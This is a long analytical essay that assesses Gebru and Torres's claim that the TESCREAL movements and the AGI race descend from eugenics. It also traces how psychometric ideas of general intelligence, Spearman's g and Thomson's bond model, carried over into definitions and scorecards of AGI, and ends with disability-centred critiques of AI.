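- Transhumanism looks forward to "posthumans" with much longer lives and greater mental powers than ours. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957, and an organised movement began in the late 1980s. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce later founded the World Transhumanist Association.
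- Extropianism, which Max More and Tom Morrow started in 1988, was the first organised form of transhumanism. "Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy. Extropians expected intelligence, order and lifespans to grow without limit, and trusted free markets more than governments to bring this about.
- Singularitarianism is the belief that AI will start to improve itself and soon change the world faster than people can understand. The word dates from 1991, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the idea famous with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).
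- Cosmism, in the modern form that Ben Goertzel set out in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), holds that our descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe. These descendants would include conscious AIs and human minds copied into computers. An older cosmism flourished in Russia from the late nineteenth century.
- Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members try to reason better by using probability theory and learning to spot common biases. It has little to do with the rationalism of Descartes.
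- Effective altruism is the attempt to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, using evidence and calculation. William MacAskill co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2011. The movement began with global poverty, but many members later turned to the risks of AI.
- Longtermism emerged among effective altruists at Oxford, including Bostrom, MacAskill and Toby Ord. Its name dates from 2017. Longtermists reason that nearly everyone who will ever live may live in the far future.

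Torres's June 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, defines a TESCREAList as anyone with links to more than one of these movements. This definition is loose enough to include someone who reads LessWrong and gives a tenth of their salary to buy mosquito nets, but has no wish to live forever or build AGI.

### The argument

Gebru and Torres's argument has six steps. The brackets show what kind of claim each one is:

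1. Eugenicists developed transhumanism (historical).
2. The other six movements grew out of transhumanism and share many of its people (historical).
3. Their followers expect advanced technology, above all AGI, to bring either paradise or extinction (historical, about what people believe).
4. The old eugenicists' prejudices persist among them, particularly about intelligence (historical, with a moral judgment built in).
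5. Their beliefs and money drive the race to build AGI (causal).
6. The race therefore carries on eugenic aims and harms the groups that eugenics harmed (moral, with a further causal claim about the harm).

Documents can establish most of the historical claims. The causal claim about the race to build AGI requires a reason to think that the race would have gone differently without these beliefs. The moral conclusion also depends on what was wrong with eugenics.

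### Julian Huxley

Julian Huxley, an evolutionary biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO, wrote in his 1957 essay "Transhumanism" that "the human species can, if it wishes, transcend itself". He wrote that it could do so as a whole rather than through a few individuals.

He was also a committed eugenicist. The University of Fribourg calls him "an unwavering promoter of eugenics" who kept up his support after the Second World War, and he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In 1962 he was a leading figure at "Man and His Future", a London meeting where scientists discussed how biological research might enhance or destroy human life.

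Globaia says that Huxley developed transhumanism during his presidency, but the essay came out two years before he became president. The mistake barely affects the argument, because he had already been the society's vice-president from 1937 to 1944. In the essay, Huxley wrote mostly about ordinary people whose abilities went to waste through poverty, illness and lack of education. But he also wanted to restrain population growth and thought the quality of people more important than their number, ideas that eugenicists of the time would have recognised.

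Gebru and Torres connect Huxley's idea to the present by dividing eugenics into two waves. First-wave eugenicists, from Galton to the 1970s, tried to change a population by influencing who had children, which takes many generations. Second-wave eugenics emerged in the 1990s, when genetic engineering and other new technologies seemed able to improve people within a single generation. Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres treat the seven movements as the prime example of this second wave.

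In the conversation with Gebru, Torres explained how one wave led to the other. Eugenicists wanted to perfect the human stock and stop it from degenerating. Some of them asked, if breeding or technology could produce the best possible human beings, why not go on to produce something better than human? On this account, transhumanists took the eugenicists' goal of a superior kind of person, made it more ambitious, and changed the method.

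Torres goes too far in saying that people "uncontroversially" consider transhumanism a version of liberal eugenics, in which parents rather than the state do the choosing. Transhumanists approve of parents picking an embryo for its genes, which is liberal eugenics, but they also approve of a woman of 60 taking a drug to live to 150, which has no effect on who has children or what they inherit. Eugenics in the usual sense is therefore only a part of transhumanism, though an important one.

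Thirty years also separate Huxley's essay from the Extropians. Gebru and Torres have some evidence that the Extropians knew of this ancestry. In 1996, members of the Extropians' mailing list worried that the media would brand transhumanists as "neo-eugenics, racist, neo-nazi, etc." Their worry doesn't show that the accusation was fair, but they had evidently noticed the resemblance.

### From transhumanism to AGI

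Torres compares the seven movements to suburbs that have spread into one another. New movements grew out of old ones, and often the same people started them. Yudkowsky, for example, was an active Extropian in the 1990s, then founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and later LessWrong.

Bostrom has links to nearly all of them. He took part in the Extropian movement, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, expects a singularity and helped found longtermism. Torres describes him as a close colleague of the cosmist Goertzel. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

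This is good evidence of a shared social world, but weaker evidence that effective altruism in particular came from transhumanism. Torres describes effective altruism as what happens when rationalists turn from reasoning to ethics, but the movement first focused on global poverty, which many people care about without having heard of transhumanism.

Gebru sees the clearest link between AGI and eugenics in Goertzel's work. She had not known what cosmism was until she read the 2007 book on AGI that he edited, and then his manifesto. She found that he wanted to create "transhuman AGI", a machine that would succeed human beings rather than serve as a tool. She had expected a subtle, roundabout connection and was surprised to conclude that "the link is direct".

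She is right that the man who popularised the term AGI was a transhumanist who wanted AGI for transhumanist reasons. He liked the name partly because it echoed psychology's "g factor", which has its own history among eugenicists. But Mark Gubrud had used the same phrase ten years earlier in a warning about weapons, and he seems to have had no such hopes for it. Since the two men reached the idea separately, and one was hopeful about it while the other was alarmed, it probably doesn't depend on the beliefs of either.

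### Paradise or extinction

Torres argues that transhumanism is a religion for people who gave up religion. Its followers hope to live forever, by stopping ageing or by copying their minds into computers. Those who die too soon can pay a company to freeze their bodies until someone can revive them. Bostrom has signed up for this, and Sam Altman of OpenAI joined the waiting list of a company that hopes to preserve brains for later copying. In this account, AGI takes the place of God, an all-knowing being that will solve our problems, and some people in the industry speak of "God-like AI". An AGI that goes wrong takes the place of the devil, and Elon Musk warned that by building AI "we are summoning the demon".

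Torres thinks this explains why people who seem to be enemies belong together. Yudkowsky thinks an AGI built under anything like present conditions would kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks the danger is small and developing AI is a moral obligation. But both hope that advanced technology will one day take humanity to the stars. On its page about the paper, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR quotes Torres calling the visions of effective altruists and effective accelerationists (who want AI to advance as fast as possible) "more or less identical".

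The numbers in longtermist writing show why its followers care so much about AGI. Bostrom has estimated that the reachable universe could hold 10^58 people living in computer simulations. In another calculation he uses 10^52 lives and supposes that the figure has only a 1% chance of being right:

- The expected number of future lives is 0.01 × 10^52 = 10^50.
- Someone lowers the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, which is 10^−20.
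- The expected gain is 10^50 × 10^−20 = 10^30 lives.

Bostrom's own figure is smaller, 10^20, but still billions of times the number of people alive today. Next to such figures, the 1.3 billion people in severe poverty count for very little. Bostrom once called the worst disasters of the past "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because they had not changed the long-term fate of the species.

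A belief in paradise or doom matters to the argument because it can make people willing to sacrifice others, though it is not eugenic in itself, and many Christians have held one for two thousand years. Gebru points out that the eugenicists of the twentieth century also wanted to do the most good possible. They weighed the welfare of future generations against the rights of people like Carrie Buck, and concluded that sterilising her was clearly justified. Longtermists could reply that the eugenicists' bad calculation doesn't discredit concern for future generations. Torres shares that concern, but objects to the claim that we must fill the universe with as many people as possible, and to what that claim could be used to excuse.

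### Remarks on intelligence and race

Gebru and Torres claim that the old prejudices are "pervasive" in the movement. Their best-known evidence is an email that Bostrom sent to the Extropian mailing list in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old graduate student in London. In it he claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Torres came across the email while researching longtermism and wrote about it in January 2023, in the first article of Truthdig's series *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*. Bostrom had by then repudiated the email, but Torres complains that he apologised for the slur without withdrawing the claim about race and intelligence.

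In a 2002 paper, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures" among the possible threats to humanity's future. He suggested that if less intellectual people went on having more children, we might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species". In 1869, Galton had the same fear about paupers and criminals. But Bostrom also thought evolution was so slow that new technology would make the problem irrelevant.

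Torres says several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve* (1994), a book on IQ and social class that became notorious for its discussion of race. Torres also names the philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired many effective altruists. In *Should the Baby Live?* (1985), Singer and Helga Kuhse defended ending the lives of some severely disabled newborns.

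The most telling example is a scoring system that doesn't mention race. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported in Vox that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested it as a way to rate people in the movement. The score was called PELTIV, for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". A person with an IQ of 100 would lose points, and only an IQ above 120 would earn any. Working on AI safety raised the score, and working on poverty or climate change lowered it.

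Henry Goddard and Lewis Terman, the American psychologists who used Binet's test for eugenics, also tried to sum up a person's value with the help of an IQ score. The resemblance is uncomfortable, although PELTIV measured a person's usefulness to a cause, and nobody lost the right to have children because of it. Employers also rank people for their own purposes when they use aptitude tests. But when a metric has "value" in its name, it is easy to go from judging people's usefulness to judging their worth, which is presumably why so many readers found PELTIV chilling.

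Torres says that once you look for discriminatory attitudes in the movement, they "pop up everywhere". A search for bad examples will find them in any large group, but it can't show how common they are because it leaves out people who never said anything objectionable. Gebru and Torres have a better case about the leaders, because Bostrom and Singer were prominent and their ideas shaped what many other members believed.

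### Money and motive

Gebru and Torres argue that these beliefs started the AGI race and keep it going. Jaiswal lists the current and former billionaires whom they connect with the movements or the movements' vision of the future. They include Musk, Altman, Andreessen, Peter Thiel, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who later went to prison for fraud. Gebru and Torres say such people have together put tens of billions of dollars into the movements and their projects. Some of them also helped found or fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

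Gebru remembers when the believers had much less influence. More than ten years before the 2023 conversation, an acquaintance returned from an effective altruism conference and told her that Thiel had called AI the most important thing to work on. She thought this was ridiculous, and other AI researchers at the time laughed at Musk's talk of demons. Torres, who was on the longtermists' side then, remembers them wondering how to get Geoffrey Hinton and other leading scientists to take superintelligence seriously. By 2023 Hinton was issuing his own warnings, and Gebru found that people in her field could no longer avoid the believers or their money.

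Neither author claims that belief explains everything. Torres writes that Microsoft and Google are "of course driven by the profit motive", but treats the ideologies as equally important. The paper also acknowledges that many people working on AGI hold none of these views and may not know how close they are to people who do. This makes the causal claim easier to believe, because an ideology can shape a project even if many of the people working on it don't share it.

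### Who is harmed

Gebru and Torres conclude that the AGI race harms the same groups that eugenics did, namely people who suffer from racism, sexism, xenophobia and prejudice against poor or disabled people. Jaiswal sorts the harms into four kinds. Companies build systems with no defined use, which nobody can properly test. These systems consume enormous resources, and the environmental damage falls most heavily on people who are already badly off. Describing the systems as if they were human lets companies avoid blame for what they do to workers and users. Companies that present AGI as a safety problem can also call themselves guardians of humanity while they sell unsafe products.

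In the 2023 conversation, Gebru gave the example of workers in Kenya who had to read violent and abusive text so that ChatGPT could learn to avoid it. One of them said that after five months of this work, he had lost his family because of his mental state. Gebru added that when CNN asked Hinton about her concerns, he treated them as minor compared with his own.

These harms are serious, but it is hard to trace them to eugenics. Clothing companies also use badly paid workers in poor countries, and mining companies pollute poor neighbourhoods, without any theory about posthumans. In an unequal world, we would expect an industry to do the most harm to the people least able to refuse it. The treatment of the Kenyan workers is a good reason to criticise OpenAI whether or not its goals descend from Huxley's ideas.

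A stronger version of the moral claim compares the aims of eugenics and the AGI project. First-wave eugenicists treated intelligence as the main measure of human quality and wanted the future to belong to those who had the most of it. People who hope that a superintelligent machine or posthuman will succeed us seem to want something similar, except that all humans would now be the inferior stock. This version depends only on ranking beings by intelligence, not on coercion or false genetics. But it applies only to people who want us to have successors, and someone who wants AGI to cure cancer and do accounting isn't obviously one of them.

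*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, develops the moral claim differently. It draws on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought takes one kind of person, "Man", and treats him as the whole of humanity. On this argument, promises to save or liberate "humanity" make the same substitution and leave out Black and other marginalised people. The 2024 paper mainly criticises the wish to build AGI, whereas *Whose Safety?* criticises the AI safety movement, many of whose members want to slow AGI down.

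### How belief helps to sell AGI

Gebru and Torres's history supports the hype charge. It starts with believers, whereas most accounts of hype start with sellers who exaggerate to attract money. People who already expect a machine saviour will see each new chatbot as a step towards it, and will forgive failures that would put off an ordinary customer. Because they believe their own claims, they can also exaggerate without lying.

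Longtermist arithmetic makes this easier still. If the future may hold 10^50 lives, even a minute chance that AGI will save or destroy them justifies spending almost anything on it. Gebru's acquaintance made this argument to her after the conference. The argument doesn't require good evidence that AGI is possible, so weak evidence doesn't count against it. DAIR notes that Altman has put the price of AGI at seven trillion dollars, and an investor who was only buying software would want to know what it could do for that money.

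Gebru calls the result a secular religion that suits billionaires very well. In her account, it teaches that their money and brains are needed to save the species, and it doesn't require them to give up their wealth to people who are poor now. It also makes a complaint of racial discrimination at one of their factories look trivial by comparison with saving the species.

This is a good explanation of why some people put money into AGI in 2010, when there was very little to show for it, but it explains less about 2026. An investor who has seen Claude help to prove the Riemann hypothesis can expect AI to be worth a great deal without believing in a coming saviour, though such faith may still help explain the seven trillion dollars.

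### Later versions

Gebru returned to the subject in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, a November 2026 podcast interview with Gil Duran. She complained that reporters now asked her how she knew that "magical machine gods don't exist". She thinks the hidden message in talk of utopia and apocalypse is that the machine will save us if the right people control it and destroy us if anyone else does. Musk, for example, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, then announced his own AI company a few months later.

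In the interview she also tied the warnings to defence contracts and to OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. She said the companies had been escalating their rhetoric because of the share sales and were now using it as an excuse not to go through with them. Both claims could be true, but an explanation that fits whether or not the companies sell shares is hard to test.

*What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026) makes a more political case. Nathalie Maréchal, introduced in Let's Talk About Sects' *Engineering Dystopia* as a policy director at Northeastern University, describes AGI as typical Silicon Valley hype that rests on an unusual set of beliefs, which she calls the "AI cult". She uses the term technofascism for the combination of this cult and the Dark Enlightenment, a movement of writers who reject democracy and would prefer something like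 rule by a chief executive. She says technofascism aims to make most people's work, and then their votes, unnecessary.

Maréchal's version adds an eighth ideology to the original seven and treats the end of democracy, rather than prejudice, as the main danger. It also describes AGI as sentient, omniscient and omnipotent. OpenAI's charter defines AGI only by the work it can do, so a machine could meet that definition without being conscious or all-powerful, though some believers may talk about AGI the way Maréchal describes. Her view of the acronym is easier to accept. Colleagues have told her that it puts them off, and she is happy to use other terms.

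One of the terms she mentions comes from the astrophysicist Adam Becker, who calls the same set of beliefs "the ideology of technological salvation". In a review for Lawfare, Henry Farrell explains that the believers in Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025) hope AGI will let them live forever, raise the dead and remake the universe. Farrell compares them to the alchemists who lived off the Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II while they looked for the Philosopher's Stone. Becker's phrase emphasises the fear of death, while Gebru and Torres emphasise the wish for superior people. Becker's emphasis may be closer to how the believers see themselves, since far more of them write about escaping death than about breeding.

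Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don't) Know It*, argues like Maréchal that the industry's warnings of extinction hide reactionary political aims. Their arguments depend less on ancestry than Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper does. If it turned out that no modern transhumanist had ever read Huxley, Gebru and Torres would lose an important link, but a billionaire who wanted to replace voters with machines would be just as dangerous. Maréchal and Wallens still need to show that these political aims, rather than ordinary greed or ambition, explain what the companies do. Even if they show this, a reader may still wonder, as Brennan does in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, whether one label for seven movements explains anything about them.

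## The case that AI inherits the ranking of people by intelligence

Gebru and Torres's history depends on who founded which movement and who knew whom. Another argument for eugenic roots, which doesn't rely on those connections, is that psychologists turned "general intelligence" into a measurable quantity in order to rank people, and that anyone who tries to build artificial general intelligence adopts the ranking along with the name, even if they have never heard of transhumanism.

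The philosopher Stephen Cave sets out the historical part of the case in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020). He asks what people have used the concept of intelligence for, rather than what intelligence is. He answers that they have mostly used it to justify the power of some people over others.

### From philosopher kings to army recruits

Plato wanted philosophers to rule because they learned quickly and loved truth, a radical proposal at the time. His pupil Aristotle used a similar idea to defend the existing social order, arguing that people with more reason were born to rule and that a man without it was "a slave by nature". He also ranked men above women, and people who worked with their minds above those who worked with their hands.

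For most of the next two thousand years, other arguments were more common. Christian Europe prized piety above cleverness, and kings claimed to rule by birth or by the will of God. Cave thinks Aristotle's view came back from the seventeenth century because republicans wanted talented rulers instead of hereditary ones, and because colonial powers needed a justification for conquering and enslaving people.

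Nineteenth-century scientists then looked for numbers to support a ranking they already believed in. They measured skulls until the results became too embarrassing, and Galton and his successors turned to measuring mental ability directly. The word "intelligence" had been fairly uncommon in English until then, and spread with eugenics.

During the First World War, American psychologists gave intelligence tests to 1.75 million army recruits. Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results in a 1923 book that ranked groups by intelligence, with "Nordic" people at the top and Black Americans at the bottom. His work contributed to much stricter immigration laws, which kept out many Jews from central and eastern Europe as Nazism was taking hold. Brigham also created the SAT, the American college admissions test. He later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless.

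Cave takes his central charge from *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. Gould objected to the way psychologists treated intelligence as a single thing, located it in the brain, gave each person a number for it, and used the numbers to "rank people in a single series of worthiness". The people at the bottom were always those whom society already treated worst. Bender cites the same book when she says that the concept of intelligence is based on race science.

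Cave claims less than Bender does. He says this history "does not impugn the entire psychometric enterprise" and takes no position on whether general intelligence exists. Gould did take one, and judging it requires some statistics.

### The general factor

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He proposed that a single ability, which he called *g* for general intelligence, contributed to performance on all of them.

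Suppose that many people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and jigsaw puzzles, and that every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5. (A correlation of 1 would mean that scores on one test perfectly predict scores on the other, and 0 would mean that they don't help.) A psychologist could look for a general factor like this:

- Rescale each test so that the scores average 0 and have a variance of 1. Variance is a measure of how widely people's scores differ. The three tests now have a total variance of 3.
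- Find the single combination of the three scores that captures as much of this variance as possible. All the correlations are equal, so the best combination weights the tests equally: G = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃) / √3, where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are a person's rescaled scores. Dividing by √3 stops G from varying more merely because it adds three scores together.
- Work out the variance of G. Each test contributes its own variance of 1, and each of the three pairs contributes twice its correlation, so the variance is (3 + 3 × 2 × 0.5) / 3 = 2.

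G therefore accounts for two of the three units of variance. If the tests had been unrelated, it would have accounted for only one, no more than any single test.

Ten tests with the same correlations would give a figure of 55%, which is similar to the figure for real tests. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* says that *g* typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance and predicts how well people do at school and work, how much they earn and how long they live.

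The pattern is therefore real, but it needn't have a single cause. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes *g* as a statistical summary from *g* as a mental capacity that makes people do well. A summary doesn't cause what it summarises, just as a price index doesn't make bread more expensive.

### Thomson's rival model

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that Spearman's correlations could arise without any general ability. He supposed that the mind has many small, independent abilities, which he called bonds, and that each test uses a random sample of them.

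Say there are 1,000 bonds, and being strong in one tells you nothing about the rest. Toss a coin for each bond to decide whether the vocabulary test uses it, so that the test uses about 500. Do the same for the arithmetic test. It also uses about 500, and about 250 of them will be bonds that the vocabulary test uses too. If a person's score is the total strength of the bonds a test uses, and all the bonds vary equally, then

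correlation = bonds shared / bonds used by each test = 250 / 500 = 0.5

A jigsaw test chosen in the same way would also correlate at 0.5 with the other two. The psychologist would find the same general factor, again accounting for two thirds of the variance, although nothing in anyone's head corresponds to it.

Supporters of a single ability point out that general factors from different sets of tests correlate almost perfectly, at above 0.95 in one study. Thomson's model predicts this as well. If you add up each person's scores on 20 of the model's tests, and then on 20 others, the two totals will correlate at 20/21, or about 0.95, because each set of tests samples nearly all the bonds.

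*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* says that researchers have largely ignored Thomson's theory but can't easily dismiss it, since it seems impossible to write a test that uses just one mental process. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* adds that psychologists paid Thomson little attention at first because his model was hard to understand. Another possible explanation is that abilities help each other grow. For example, reading improves a child's vocabulary, and a better vocabulary makes reading easier.

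Gould was therefore right that a general factor doesn't prove that intelligence is one thing in the brain. But people can still be ranked under Thomson's model. Someone with many strong bonds will tend to do well on every test, and their total score will still predict how they do at school. A eugenicist could have used Thomson's mathematics as easily as Spearman's, so the objection to ranking people's worth can't depend on which model is correct.

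### From people to machines

The founders of AGI research borrowed openly from psychology. Goertzel liked the name "AGI" partly because it recalled the *g* factor. Shane Legg, who suggested the name, later wrote the best-known formal definition of machine intelligence with Marcus Hutter. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) describes their formula as a measure of how well an agent performs in all computable environments, with more weight given to simpler ones.

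Legg and Hutter arrived at the formula by collecting definitions from psychologists, starting with Binet's, and looking for what the definitions had in common. They wrote that arguments about intelligence get heated because they concern "how we measure and value humans", and they mentioned comparisons between men and women and between white and Black people. They still thought psychologists broadly agreed on how to measure intelligence.

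An IQ score is a position in a group, since the average is 100 by definition and one person can rise only if others fall. Legg and Hutter wanted their formula to give an absolute measure instead, because machines have no natural population to compare them with. They also suggested that the human brain is so specialised for human senses that our universal intelligence might not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms.

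The formula still ranks every possible agent on one scale, but the order depends on the choice of programming language. The formula treats an environment as simple if a short program can describe it, and the program's length varies with the language. Legg and Hutter say that changing the language makes little difference to the length, but *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) lists this dependence as one of the measure's main problems. If a different language shortens the program for one environment by 20 bits, that environment gets about a million times as much weight, which could reverse the order of two agents with different strengths. Whoever picks the language is deciding how much each problem matters, though it would be strange to call that decision eugenic.

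*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, has a more direct link to the ranking of people. The paper, which describes early tests of GPT-4 in mathematics, programming, medicine and law, takes its definition of intelligence from a 1994 newspaper statement by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson. The statement calls intelligence a "very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. Legg and Hutter had quoted the same words and called them mainstream because 52 experts had signed the statement.

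Gottfredson wrote the statement during the row over *The Bell Curve*, and it also discusses average differences in IQ between racial groups. A reader who follows the reference from a paper about GPT-4 will soon find the argument Gould was attacking. But the definition itself doesn't mention race, inheritance or anyone's worth, and most people who reject the rest of the statement would accept the abilities it lists. The Microsoft researchers could have taken a similar list from a dictionary. They were wrong to treat the statement as a neutral consensus, because its signatories were taking part in a bitter dispute.

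### Ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues took more than a definition from psychology. Their scoring system for AGI adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most makers of IQ tests now use in some form. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes its three levels, with *g* at the top, 16 broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. Hendrycks and his co-authors left out six of the broad abilities, mostly physical or sensory ones such as touch and smell, and based their ten categories on the rest. Each category is worth 10 points:

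| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The paper's inheritance from human intelligence testing is easy to document. Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory for human testing, co-wrote the paper. It also compares overall intelligence to an engine's horsepower, and credits the comparison to Arthur Jensen, the psychologist who became notorious in 1969 for suggesting that genes explained part of the IQ gap between Black and white Americans.

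But the system scores AI models, not people, and it adds up ten separate scores rather than calculating *g*. Its developers recommend publishing all ten because the total could mislead, and they use the scores mainly to find out what a model can't do. The theory's age is also an advantage. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists had settled the list of abilities beforehand, so a model can't pass by excelling at a favourable few. An AI company would find it hard to bend such a test to suit its latest model, although someone still had to decide how to adapt the tests to machines and how to weight each ability.

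If the scale were applied to people, a deaf adult would lose most of the points for auditory processing and a blind adult most of those for visual processing. Neither could reach the 100% that stands for general intelligence, however brilliant they were, because the scale's "well-educated adult" can evidently see and hear. Legg and Hutter recount a similar problem with older IQ tests, which relied heavily on words and so put deaf people at a disadvantage. David Wechsler redesigned the tests partly for this reason. Hendrycks and his co-authors don't propose to score anyone, and they admit that their examples are specific to English and to certain cultures.

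### Do AI models have a general factor?

Researchers have also asked whether language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as people do. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac examined 591 models in 2024 and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance across 12 tests. They thought "achievement" was a better name for this factor than "intelligence", because the tests mostly measured what the models had already learned and gave little evidence that they could solve unfamiliar problems.

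Krakauer studied models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that, across 19 of them, one factor accounted for 90% of the variance on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. This was partly because newer models were better at everything. When he removed the effect of release date, the figure fell to 77%, which is still higher than is usual for people.

He also found signs that the factor was weakening. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, it accounted for 92% of the variance on four tests. Among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to release models specialised for reasoning, it accounted for 64%. He concludes that AI is moving from a single general ability towards a variety of specialised ones.

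This conclusion needs much more evidence. Four models are far too few, as Krakauer acknowledges, and when he pooled the new models with the old ones, the figure stayed above 90%. The best models were also close to full marks on some tests, which leaves little variance to analyse. His data end before the advances of 2026.

Thomson's warning applies to machines too. Companies train their models on much of the same text and try to improve their scores on the same well-known tests, so the scores would rise together even if the models had no single capacity for intelligence. In one respect, a single number describes models worse than people. People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, so an average hides fairly little. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a model's average can hide the complete absence of an ability. GPT-5's scores, for example,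 were perfect in mathematics but showed no ability to form new memories, a combination that would be very rare in a person.

### What the old ranking might do to AI

Cave suggests that people in AI give intelligence too much credit. In 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other scientists wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence", and an open letter signed by about 8,000 people repeated the claim. Cave thinks that for most of the past two thousand years, people would have found this plainly false. Even Galton believed that achievement also required zeal and hard work. Ian Deary, a psychologist who studies intelligence, says that intelligence tests don't measure creativity, wisdom, altruism or many other things we value.

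Cave also thinks this attitude affects who works in AI. A 2015 study of American universities found fewer women and African Americans in fields whose members thought success required raw brilliance. Computer science was one of those fields. The finding fits his argument, but a comparison between fields can't show that the belief in brilliance kept anyone out.

His suggestion about jobs has held up less well. In 2020 he suspected that people worried too much about lawyers and other professionals, because society associates intelligence with the professional class, so an "intelligent" machine seems to threaten them. He expected already marginalised people to suffer more. That may still be true of the harm overall, but Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and programmers had good reason to worry about their jobs.

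Cave explains the fear of superintelligence in a similar way. People who believe that the clever are entitled to rule the less clever will naturally expect a cleverer machine to enslave them. He adds that affluent white men have the most to lose, because their privilege has rested on a claim to superior intelligence. This may well explain why the fear comes easily to some people, but it doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. Mark Gubrud's 1997 warning, for instance, was about how fast automated factories could produce weapons, and whether it was sound doesn't depend on any belief that the clever should rule.

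### Dehumanisation

Bender makes the moral argument most fully in a February 2026 public lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (Bender, 2026). She defines dehumanisation as failing to see another person as fully human, acting in a way that expresses this failure, or being on the receiving end of it. In her sense, being fully human means having all human rights and an inner life, and being welcome as one's full self.

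She thinks comparing brains with computers is harmful, and cites the researchers Alexis Baria and Keith Cross, who argue that it makes people's minds seem simpler than they are and computers seem wiser than they are. They connect the comparison with a ranking of reason above emotion, which people have used to justify the power of humans over animals, men over women, and one race over another. Under that ranking, a machine with no emotions can seem more trustworthy than any person.

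Bender's most specific complaint concerns deafblind people. In December 2021 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argued that it was "modality chauvinism" to say that language models can't understand anything because they lack certain senses. He cited the writings of Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child, and of Daniel Kish, who is blind and finds his way by listening for echoes. Bender replies that nobody has shown that language models have inner lives or relationships, so she thinks the analogy likens people, because of their disability, to something that is clearly not human. She lists as a recent case the February 2026 article in *Nature* by Chen and his co-authors, which used Stephen Hawking as an example.

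The analogy doesn't have to imply that. Keller is a counterexample to the claim that nothing can understand the world without sight and hearing, and she is a good one because everyone agrees that she had a complete human mind. The comparison with a language model is only that both lack certain senses.

But the analogy proves much less than its users want. Keller could touch, smell and taste, and she learned language from a teacher who spelled words into her hand while she felt the things they named. Her life shows that people can do without sight and hearing, but not that a system can do without a body or anyone to talk to while it learns. Bender at least has a point about manners, because engineers who want to dignify a machine repeatedly compare it to disabled people and seldom ask what disabled people think of the comparison.

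### Worthy and unworthy minds

Rua Williams, who teaches at Purdue University, puts disability at the centre of the argument in *Disabling Intelligences* (2025). Its main claim, which Quinn (2026) quotes in a review of the same title, is that eugenics separated "worthy and unworthy life" and AI is now producing "a separation between worthy and unworthy minds". Riffer, in another review with that title, says that Williams places AI within old eugenic myths about intelligence and hierarchy.

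Many of the book's examples are systems that already sort people, such as programs that help decide who gets a mortgage or what medical care an insurer will pay for. In the interview *Disability and the Metaeugenic Heart of AI*, Williams says developers discard disabled people as outliers when they should treat them as evidence that the system has failed. For example, suppose a program assesses video interviews for jobs, and one applicant in 100 has a stammer. If the program wrongly rejects all of those applicants and judges everyone else correctly, it is 99% accurate, and its developer may be satisfied with it.

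Williams also has some evidence about attitudes, from a study they led of how computer science students reason about ethics. The students seemed unable to recognise disabled people as a vulnerable group. When an automated decision would have killed a disabled person, the students either didn't notice or thought it inevitable and unremarkable.

Williams calls the underlying problem "metaeugenics". UMBC's *Disabling Intelligences* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Williams, defines metaeugenics as the internalised beliefs that drive eugenic behaviour in personal life as well as in politics. People can apply these beliefs to themselves. Riffer retells a story from the book about a student whom Williams encouraged to trust their own writing rather than use AI. The student kept using AI and became less open about it, apparently because they felt they weren't good enough.

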